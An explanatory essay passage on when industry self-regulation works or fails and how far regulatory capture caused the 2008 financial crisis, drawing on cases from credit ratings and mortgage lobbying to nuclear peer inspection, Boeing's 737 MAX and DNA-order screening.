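Gujarat kept much of the new system. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can pick them. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. Who pays for the audit seems to matter less than whether the plant can use the payment to influence the result.

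### What changed for credit ratings

American reforms from 2008 on still let issuers choose their rating agencies. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the agencies that they would charge for their ratings upfront. An agency would then lose less money by disappointing a customer, but the customer could still go elsewhere next time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the firms they rated.

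That May, the US Senate had voted for a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new structured product. The final Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. But issuers still choose and pay their raters, and *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) continues to treat the conflict of interest as a concern.

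Assigning agencies at random would give them less reason to improve their methods, because each would be sure of its share of the work and a poor agency would get as many customers as a good one. In Gujarat, the re-checks and bonuses dealt with this problem because an engineer could measure the same chimney again, typically within a couple of weeks. An AAA rating can't be checked that quickly. When only about one AAA bond in 500 defaults in ten years, it takes a great many bonds, or a crisis, to show that an agency's ratings have been too generous.

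## How much of the 2008 crisis did self-regulation and capture cause?

Voluntary supervision, overly generous credit ratings and self-serving risk models all failed before 2008, but those failures may not have caused the crisis. Blaming capture requires evidence that industry influence changed the rules and that better rules would have changed the outcome, while blaming self-regulation requires only evidence that compulsory rules would have restrained the firms. The best data come from mortgage lending, because American lenders must disclose both their loans and their lobbying.

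### Did lenders that lobbied make riskier loans?

Ameriquest and Countrywide were two of the largest American mortgage lenders. Between 2002 and 2006, Ameriquest spent $20.5 million on donations and lobbying and Countrywide spent $8.7 million, reportedly to defeat laws against predatory lending. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) tested whether lenders that lobbied behaved differently from the rest. They matched about 250 firms that lobbied to federal mortgage records, which cover almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas.

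American firms must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each. To estimate spending on mortgage lobbying, Igan and colleagues identified the bills on mortgage lending and securitization, and divided each firm's spending evenly among the issues it listed. If a firm spent $300 lobbying on trade, banking and housing, they would assign $200 to banking and housing. If only one of the two bills it listed under those two issues concerned mortgages, they would count half of the $200 as mortgage lobbying. By this rough measure, the matched lenders spent about half a billion dollars on mortgage lobbying between 1999 and 2006.

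Igan and colleagues measured risk mainly by the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. Lenders that lobbied lent 2.02 times income on average, and other lenders lent 2.00 times. But the lenders that lobbied were also larger and had richer customers. After adjusting for such differences and for local conditions, the ratio was about 0.15 higher at lenders that lobbied, or 8% of the average. For a borrower earning $50,000, that is an extra $7,500 of debt. The adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on them.

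Igan and colleagues also found differences in what happened to the loans and the lenders:

- *Securitization.* When a lender's lobbying rose by one standard deviation, the proportion of its loans that it sold rose by 11%, and its lending grew 3 percentage points faster. (Lobbying lenders still sold a smaller share of their loans than others did, 63% against 71%.)
- *Delinquencies.* In areas where lobbying lenders' market share had grown one standard deviation faster, the share of mortgages behind on payments in 2008 was almost 1.5 percentage points higher. The average was about 17%.
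- *Share prices.* Around the collapses of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, lobbying lenders' shares did 21% worse than those of other lenders, after adjusting for the market. In the month the government announced its bank bailout, they did 27% to 30% better. These estimates rest on only about 45 firms.
- *Bailouts.* Lobbying lenders were 7 percentage points more likely to receive bailout money, which fewer than 1% of all lenders got. Sixteen of the 20 biggest spenders on lobbying received some.

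### Did lobbying buy lax rules, or do risk-takers lobby more?

A lender that plans to make risky loans has the most to lose from a strict law, so it will lobby hardest against one. It might have made the same loans without lobbying. Igan and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, though they ran several tests that narrow the possibilities.

Lenders that lobbied only on financial matters other than mortgages, such as money laundering, had slightly lower loan-to-income ratios, and their growth was not associated with higher delinquencies. This makes it unlikely that politically active lenders are riskier in general. But it does little to resolve the main problem, because a risk-taking mortgage lender would naturally lobby on mortgage bills.

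They also compared each lender with itself over time, which controls for any permanent difference between cautious and reckless firms. The link between lobbying and risk remained but was much smaller. This comparison doesn't rule out that a lender changed its strategy and its lobbying in the same year.

State laws provide the most useful test. North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending in 1999, and all but six states had one by 2007. Where these laws applied, lenders that lobbied the federal government cut their loan-to-income ratios more than other lenders did. Their lobbying probably didn't determine when each state acted, so this is decent evidence that strict rules would have restrained the lenders that fought them.

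Igan and colleagues used instrumental variables to isolate differences in lenders' growth that were unrelated to local loan quality. They weighted lenders' 1998 market shares by the distance from each lender's headquarters to Washington, on the theory that lobbying costs more from farther away. The estimated effect on delinquencies almost tripled. The instruments were somewhat weak, with an F-statistic of 9.63 where researchers usually want at least 10, though a method better suited to weak instruments gave nearly the same answer. But even perfect instruments would show only that these lenders' growth raised delinquencies, not that lobbying made the growth possible.

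In *Discussion* (2011), a record of economists' comments on the paper, Frederic Mishkin suggests another explanation, that large firms may both lobby more and take more risk. Igan and colleagues did adjust for size. Lenders may also have sincerely expected house prices to keep rising and lobbied to tell Congress so. Igan and colleagues doubt this, because the gap in loan-to-income ratios widened in 2005–07, when signs of trouble were visible, and because optimistic lenders would have kept more of their loans.

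They tried to separate two possible benefits of lobbying, looser rules for everyone and favours for the firm that lobbies. Among lenders that were already risky in 1999, those that later lobbied had ratios 0.14 higher than those that did not, and they attribute this difference to favours. Among lenders that did not lobby, the risky ones had ratios 0.16 higher than the others, and they attribute this to free-riding on looser rules. Neither inference is convincing, since risky lenders probably differ from cautious ones whatever the rules are.

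The study could also understate how much lobbying mattered, because it compares lenders with each other. If lobbyists blocked a bill that would have restrained every lender in the country, then every lender's loans got riskier, and the comparison would miss it. Finding that effect requires looking at the bills themselves. Igan and colleagues report that 93% of bills to tighten the rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law. This is weaker evidence of lobbying's influence than it seems, because most bills in Congress fail, including most of the bills they list that would have loosened the rules.

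### Congress heard from borrowers too

In *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) examined more than 700 House of Representatives votes on affordable housing, homeownership and subprime lending. For each vote, they tested whether campaign money from the mortgage industry and the share of people in the district with poor credit scores each predicted how members voted, after adjusting for ideology, income, race and other factors. By chance alone, each would seem to matter in about 5% of votes.

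Campaign contributions from the mortgage industry predicted congressional votes on 3% of roll calls in 1995–96 and about 20% in 2003–04. The share of subprime borrowers in a member's district predicted votes on 30% of roll calls in 1997–98 and about 70% in 2003–04. Contributions from other financial firms did not become similarly more predictive over the period. Because the method ignores whether each factor predicted votes for or against a bill, it cannot show that lenders and borrowers wanted the same thing on every bill.

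The mortgage industry gave increasingly to members of Congress whose voters were most likely to want subprime loans. Between 2002 and 2006, its contributions grew by about 80 percentage points more in districts where the share of subprime borrowers was one standard deviation larger. The sums were small, averaging $3,306 per district in each two-year Congress. They may have bought members' votes or merely helped sympathetic politicians win, but Mian and colleagues point out that either would make Congress friendlier to lenders.

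Members of Congress had a reason to support easy credit even without money from lenders, which complicates the case for capture. The American Dream Downpayment Act of 2003, which offered $200 million a year to help poorer families buy homes, passed the House without objection.

The evidence that money swayed votes is somewhat stronger for the rescue than for the boom. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi studied the October 2008 vote on the bank bailout in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (2009). A one-standard-deviation increase in (logged) contributions from financial firms went with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of voting yes. Contributions made no difference among the 24 members who were not running again, and so had no campaign to fund, but that is a small group. Because the vote came after the crash, it could have helped cause the crash only if bankers had been counting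 on a rescue.

### One commission, three explanations

The ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about what had happened. According to Insurance Journal, only its six Democrats endorsed the main report. Three Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority called the crisis avoidable. It blamed more than 30 years of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation, which the financial industry had "actively pushed" at every turn. Its best evidence is the list of powers that regulators had but did not use and warnings they ignored. One warning was the spread of "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* notes that 68% of the option mortgages Countrywide and Washington Mutual made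 in 2005 required little or no documentation.

In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the dissenters Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argued that the majority had listed bad events rather than explained the crisis. Thomas (2011) said in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services* that they had looked for causes that were "individually necessary and together sufficient", and they found ten. In their account, savings from China and the oil exporters made borrowing cheap in America and Europe. A housing bubble, bad mortgages, wrong credit ratings, concentrated bets on housing and too little capital followed, and the chain ended in a panic. They thought "too much regulation" was as simplistic an explanation as "too little".

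The dissenters' test for a cause is very strict. If lax regulation had doubled the damage from a crisis that would have happened anyway, it would not count as a necessary cause, but anyone deciding how to regulate banks would want to know about it. The dissenters are also closer to the majority than their language suggests. They accept that ineffective regulation and supervision partly explain Countrywide's lending and AIG's failure, and a stricter regulator could have limited several of their ten causes.

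Wallison thought government housing policy was the cause. The housing department required the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to devote a set share of their purchases to loans for people on low and moderate incomes. Mian and colleagues recount that the department raised this share from 42% to 50% in 2000 and to 56% in 2004. The two companies bought almost no subprime mortgage securities in 2000 but $434 billion of them between 2004 and 2006. Wallison counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages by 2008, about half of all American home loans.

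Much of the buying came after private firms had built the subprime market, which weakens his argument. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority concluded that Fannie and Freddie contributed to the crisis but "followed rather than led" Wall Street. American housing targets also cannot explain housing bubbles in Spain or Ireland, or the boom in commercial property.

Fannie and Freddie were among the mortgage industry's largest campaign contributors, and Fannie alone accounted for 20% of the industry's lobbying in 2004. In May 2007 the House voted 383 to 36 that a proposed new regulator should consider only the danger that the companies' portfolios posed to the companies themselves, not to the financial system, though the bill died in the Senate. If lobbying helped to protect two firms with a public guarantee and very little capital, then Wallison's best example of bad government is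 also an example of weak-rule capture, even though his account is usually presented as an alternative to capture.

### The rule that did not triple leverage

A popular but false account of the crisis says that the SEC limited investment banks to $12 or $15 of debt for each dollar of capital until 2004, when it abolished the limit at the banks' request, and that leverage then rose to 30 or 40 to 1. This would be a clear example of capture if it were true. In a 2012 review of 21 books about the crisis, the economist Andrew Lo used it to warn how easily a false account can spread among newspapers and academics.

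The 2004 rule did not remove a cap on the whole banking group's leverage, because there was none. The figures of 30 or 40 to 1 are for the whole group, but the old limit applied only to its broker-dealer subsidiaries. The large firms did not use that limit even for their subsidiaries. Since 1975 they had been able to choose a different test, which required capital equal to 2% of what their customers owed them.

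The history of leverage does not fit the story either. *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, gives 1998 figures for four of the five banks. Three of the four had leverage of 28 to 1 or more that year, higher than in 2006.

Leverage rose after 2004, and the new rule may have contributed, but leverage also rose at banks the rule did not cover. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* gives the Commission's figures for Citigroup, which went from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 in 2007, or 48 to 1 counting debts it had moved off its books. The SEC's failure was that it never set a leverage limit for the whole group, before 2004 or after. That failure is harder to blame on lobbying, because there was no group-wide limit for lobbyists to get repealed.

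### Supervised banks, European banks and Canada

Firms under compulsory supervision mostly did not do much better than those that regulated themselves, which suggests that self-regulation was not the main cause of the crisis. Among supervised banks, Washington Mutual collapsed, Wachovia had to sell itself, and the government had to rescue Citigroup. Ben Bernanke told the Commission that 12 of the 13 most important American financial firms had been at risk of failing within a week or two. Those firms answered to several different regulators.

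The majority replies that regulators could have restrained Citigroup and chose not to. That is fair, but it changes the criticism from a lack of rules to a failure to enforce them.

The dissenters' strongest evidence comes from Europe. Hennessey and colleagues list ten European countries where large financial firms failed, many of them with stricter rules than America's, and ask how the industry's influence in Washington could explain those failures. Washington's mistakes partly explain them, because they also hurt banks abroad. German banks, for example, had bought a lot of American housing risk. European banks may also have influenced their own regulators, and they used the same international capital rules and the same credit ratings. But Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles of their own, under very different systems of mortgage finance, so a banking crisis evidently did not require industry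 influence in Washington.

Even given this comparison, better rules might have made a difference. Hennessey and colleagues include Australia among the countries with a housing bubble, but not among those where large firms failed. None of Canada's big banks failed or received an injection of public capital. Canada's regulator generally limited a bank's total assets to 20 times its capital, however safe the assets were according to the bank's models. Canadian banks kept most of the mortgages they made, and borrowers with small down payments had to have mortgage insurance.

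Canada is an imperfect test because its government bought tens of billions of dollars of insured mortgages from the banks to keep them lending, and the country differed from the United States in many other ways. Still, its experience counts against the view that capture is inevitable. A handful of large banks dominate Canadian banking, the kind of small, high-stakes group that Olson expected to organise well, yet the leverage limit survived.

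### Which failures needed capture?

The weak oversight of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the hardest case to explain without industry influence. Ignorance is a poor explanation because the Treasury had asked Congress for a stronger regulator, and the companies spent heavily to protect their position. But many voters also wanted what the companies provided. The thrift regulator's patience with Washington Mutual also looks like capture, because the regulator's own examiners had found the problems and the agency depended on the bank's fees. Industry influence was also likely in the failure of federal bills against predatory lending, but its effect is unknown. None of these cases meets the strict standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss propose.

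A shared mistake is enough to explain other failures. University endowments and public pension funds took on the same housing risk as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch because they all trusted the ratings and doubted that house prices could fall across the whole country at once. The Federal Reserve's refusal to set mortgage standards may be another example, unless Greenspan's doubts about intervention were a product of cultural capture.

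The inflow of foreign savings did not depend on capture or a regulator's mistake, and neither did the panic once lenders could not tell which firms were sound. Cheap credit would probably have produced an American housing boom under almost any regulator. But the state lending laws and the Canadian leverage limit suggest that firm rules, properly enforced, would have left fewer bad loans and more capital to absorb the losses. Lobbying was one reason the United States lacked such rules, but nobody has found a way to measure how much it contributed.

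## When has self-regulation worked in other industries and new technologies?

Self-regulation failed badly in finance, but the record elsewhere is mixed. After an accident at an American nuclear plant in 1979, the country's reactor owners began inspecting one another, and the reactors now run much more reliably. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in India in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct, but they cut their pollution no faster than companies that hadn't adopted it. Companies in both industries feared what the public and the government might do next.

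### How much self-regulation does it take to stop a law?

In March 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were trying to head off legal restrictions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of this motive, with pollution as the example. It has three stages:

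1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. The public sees the cut and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they go ahead, the firms lobby against them.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Firms can foresee the later stages, so they may cut pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

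Suppose each 1% cut in pollution is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $6 million. If the firms do nothing, a campaign costing $200 million would win a law that cuts pollution by 50%. The public would come out $300 million ahead. The industry would pay $300 million for the cuts and, say, $50 million for lobbying.

A voluntary cut of 30% would also be worth $300 million to the public, but it would not be enough to prevent the campaign, because people could accept the cut and then campaign for more. Under certain conditions, Maxwell and colleagues show, each voluntary cut raises the total that a campaign would eventually achieve. If each point of voluntary cuts raises that total by 0.2 points, a voluntary cut of *v* percent prevents a campaign when:

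**10*v* ≥ 10(50 + 0.2*v*) − 200**

The smallest cut that works is 37.5%. It costs the industry $225 million instead of $350 million, and gives the public $375 million instead of $300 million, so both sides gain.

The firms cut pollution less when the public is harder to organise. If a campaign cost $400 million, a 12.5% cut would prevent it, and at $500 million the firms would not need to cut pollution at all. Very cheap campaigns can also end self-regulation. If campaigning were free, the industry would have to cut pollution by 62.5% to prevent a law, at a cost of $375 million, and it would be cheaper to fight the law.

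Maxwell and colleagues cite 17 toxic chemicals whose emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no law limited them. Emissions per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the idea that firms responded to the threat of a law. But from 1987 a federal law made factories report their toxic emissions, and the government published the figures, so firms may instead have been responding to embarrassment or to nervous investors.

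The model's optimistic conclusion depends on firms being unable to reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have already built cleaner factories, and on the public being able to see what the firms have done. A promise to behave well often meets neither condition.

### A chemical code without penalties

The leak in India came from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

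Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of their waste but could choose how much to reduce it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a programme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

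King and Lenox compared each factory's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected of a factory of its size and type. The companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers when it began. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sector. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but few companies had joined or left, so that test had little data to draw on. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. Members seem to have improved at about the same pace as before 1990, while non-members sped up.

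Simply comparing members with non-members can make the programme look worse or better than it is. It would look worse if companies with dirty, outdated plants joined because they needed help, and better if companies that local rules would soon force to clean up joined because membership cost them little extra.

The raw figures make Responsible Care look more effective than it was. Air pollution, weighted by toxicity and measured per employee, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6% a year elsewhere. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper published in revised form in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They used the fact that when a company joins, all its plants join. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, so its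 plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if pollution falls there anyway, the programme is probably the cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such fall in data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Some versions of their analysis suggested that membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress. Their method fails if plants in the same company share cleaner technology, since a plant in Louisiana might then benefit directly from the work in New Jersey. They ran statistical checks for this problem. Two studies with different methods found no sign that the code helped, though it would be rash to conclude that it made pollution worse.

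The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a companion study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, looked at accidents serious enough to kill a worker or put three in hospital, and concluded that membership made them less likely. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, who may never trace it to its source. A code that mainly spreads good practice may be enough when companies already want to prevent the harm.

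From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. That fixed an obvious weakness, but the experiment with factory audits in Gujarat suggests that outside checks work much better when the company cannot choose a lenient auditor.

### Why nuclear plants inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility, because voters and politicians were unlikely to blame only the plant's owner. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees titled his book about them *Hostages of Each Other* because one careless company could ruin the rest.

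The utilities also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The nuclear advocate Devanney calls the act a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, so the political danger to the utilities was probably greater than the financial one.

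The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the most detailed account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each nuclear site. About two-thirds of them were on loan from the industry, but nobody on short-term loan could inspect their own employer. INPO paid its permanent staff industry salaries, which a public agency can rarely do.

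INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

INPO's grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged well-run plants less. The insurer also required plants to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had ever tried to leave INPO, and INPO had never needed to suspend one. A suspended member would have struggled to get insurance, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

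Besides the insurer, INPO could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job, but the owner did too little to fix the problems. Only the NRC could order the plant to shut down, and INPO's concerns prompted it to do so. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

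INPO's results look impressive. In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 a typical plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and electricity deregulation later gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. Both INPO and the NRC failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor vessel's steel lid. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in a presentation that self-regulation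 is "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO shows plants' reports only to a few people, which may make plants more candid, but the public has to trust INPO's word that the inspections are tough. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The oil spill commission saw American aviation as another success. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some engineers employed by manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, and the commission called this a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. Seven years later, in October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

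The FAA wrote the rules and could withhold its approval, so this was not strictly self-regulation, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA used to appoint the engineers who did this work, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. By the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

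In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood the system, partly because Boeing had given the agency fragmented information.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

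Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. But it was also racing to match a new Airbus, and the people under pressure were more aware of the schedule than of the danger. INPO also relied on the industry's own experts, but they inspected other companies' plants and then went home, whereas Boeing's engineers had to tell their own managers that the plane was not ready. In late 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each engineer individually and banned managers from interfering with the engineers' work.

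### Gene splicing and mail-order DNA

The most famous case of self-restraint over a new technology comes from biology. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk.

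In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grantees had to follow. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval, the NIH took away some of his grants. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would. Congress considered stricter laws but passed none.

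It is hard to say how much harm the pause or the guidelines prevented. The experiments proved less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Asilomar shows that competitors can stop work voluntarily, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The pause lasted only about seven months, the field was small, and many of its members depended on the same funder.

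A customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA to order, so in 2009 several large suppliers formed a consortium whose members screen both the customer and the sequence. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can undercut the others.

In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. A customer who can spread an order across many suppliers needs only some of them to be careless. That weakness remains even though a supplier might reasonably answer that this customer was a real laboratory and that a fragment is harmless by itself.

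In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, using funding as leverage as the NIH had once done with its grants. The rule was due to take effect in stages from 2025, but in May of that year President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 no federal law required American suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

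### What happened when the threat of a privacy law receded

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let American websites regulate themselves on privacy, but warned that it might ask for a law if they failed. Its survey in 2000 found that 88% of sites posted some kind of privacy statement, up from 14% two years earlier. But only 20% of sites that collected personal information at least partly met all four of its basic standards: telling visitors what the site collects, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. Among the most popular sites the share was 42%. The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

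The threat faded in 2001, when a new FTC chairman decided to enforce existing laws rather than seek new ones, and Congress passed no general privacy law. A group of online advertisers that had agreed on a privacy code in 2000 soon shrank from a dozen members to two, though the dot-com crash probably explains some of that. The model in which companies regulate themselves to prevent a law would predict such a retreat, because a company can abandon a privacy promise much more easily than a cleaner factory.

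The private seals meant to identify trustworthy sites had the same weakness as Responsible Care. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and they paid the company that awarded it. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it advertised.

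Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in 2018. Two years later the European Commission complained that they applied it unevenly and that nobody could properly measure the results. A stricter version followed in 2022, and Twitter withdrew in 2023.

Since July 2025 the code has been tied to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Signing is still optional, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign, and signatories must undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with their commitments. The link to the law makes leaving less attractive, but whether the code reduces disinformation remains hard to measure. Critics also worry that officials could use such a code to press platforms into removing lawful speech, a risk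 that doesn't arise with rules on reactor maintenance, for example.

### When a promise to self-police is real

The threat of a law gets companies to promise self-regulation, but it does not ensure that they keep the promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had committed to finding and reporting their own breaches of environmental law. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties. A factory already in trouble may agree to whatever will satisfy the regulator.

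Factories with poor records were also less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, so self-policing worked worst where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can be a useful supplement to ordinary enforcement but not a replacement for it.

The law professor Aram Gavoor argues in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) that self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, because the alternatives are weak. Congress is slow and divided. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules. Federal AI policy changes with each president, and the states are passing conflicting laws.

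Gavoor favours private organisations with enforceable rules, audits and real penalties, such as the loss of a certificate that customers demand, rather than mere statements of good intentions. Government could help by buying only from companies that meet the standards, and Congress could later write those standards into law and override conflicting state rules. He has a good argument on speed and expertise. INPO was running within a year of Three Mile Island and has hired people whom a public agency could not afford.

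Antitrust law is the main obstacle, as Gavoor acknowledges, because competitors who agree to punish a rival may be breaking it. King and Lenox thought this was one reason Responsible Care had so few penalties. Maxwell and colleagues would let companies coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts, since each is otherwise tempted to free-ride. But a group that can shut a company out of the market for being unsafe can also shut out a cheaper competitor, so an antitrust exemption could lead to entry-barrier capture.

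City Journal, whose writer supports Gavoor's plan, quotes him as saying that when industries regulate themselves effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". He gives this as a reason for companies to take part. But the same threat also keeps companies to their commitments afterwards, as American websites showed when it faded. Gavoor wants to rely on private bodies because agencies are weak, but INPO needed a strong agency to deal with Peach Bottom.

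### What the successes had in common

| Scheme | Who checked | Penalty for failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The company itself | Expulsion, never used | No sign of less pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Experts from other companies | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, federal shutdown | Large improvement, though the NRC shares the credit |
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Boeing employees, with thin FAA supervision | FAA could refuse approval | Two crashes |
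| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | Local committees and the NIH | Loss of grants | Wide compliance; risk smaller than feared |
| DNA-order screening | The supplier itself | Almost none | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped test orders |
| Website privacy, 1998–2000 | The website, or a seal company it paid | Loss of the seal | 20% met basic standards |

The clearest difference between self-regulation that worked and self-regulation that failed is whether the checkers' careers or fees depended on the company they were checking. Whether they came from the industry mattered less. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, likewise lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective schemes, along with outside coercion and a way to revise the rules.

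Penalties worked when members could not escape them by leaving the scheme. Biologists needed grants and reactor operators needed insurance, so they could not leave, whereas a website could operate without a privacy seal. The power to exclude members usually came from someone outside the scheme who controlled something they needed.

For self-regulation to work, outside pressure also had to last. After political opposition blocked rules in the United States on coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency deferred to the utilities' voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The oil spill commission cited this case as a warning against treating self-policing as a substitute for government.

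There are too few cases to show how much each condition contributes, especially since INPO had all of them at once. New companies are now putting its model under strain. A start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility with ten of them, and in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. In April, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new reactors quickly belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and most of the new developers are still years from generating power.

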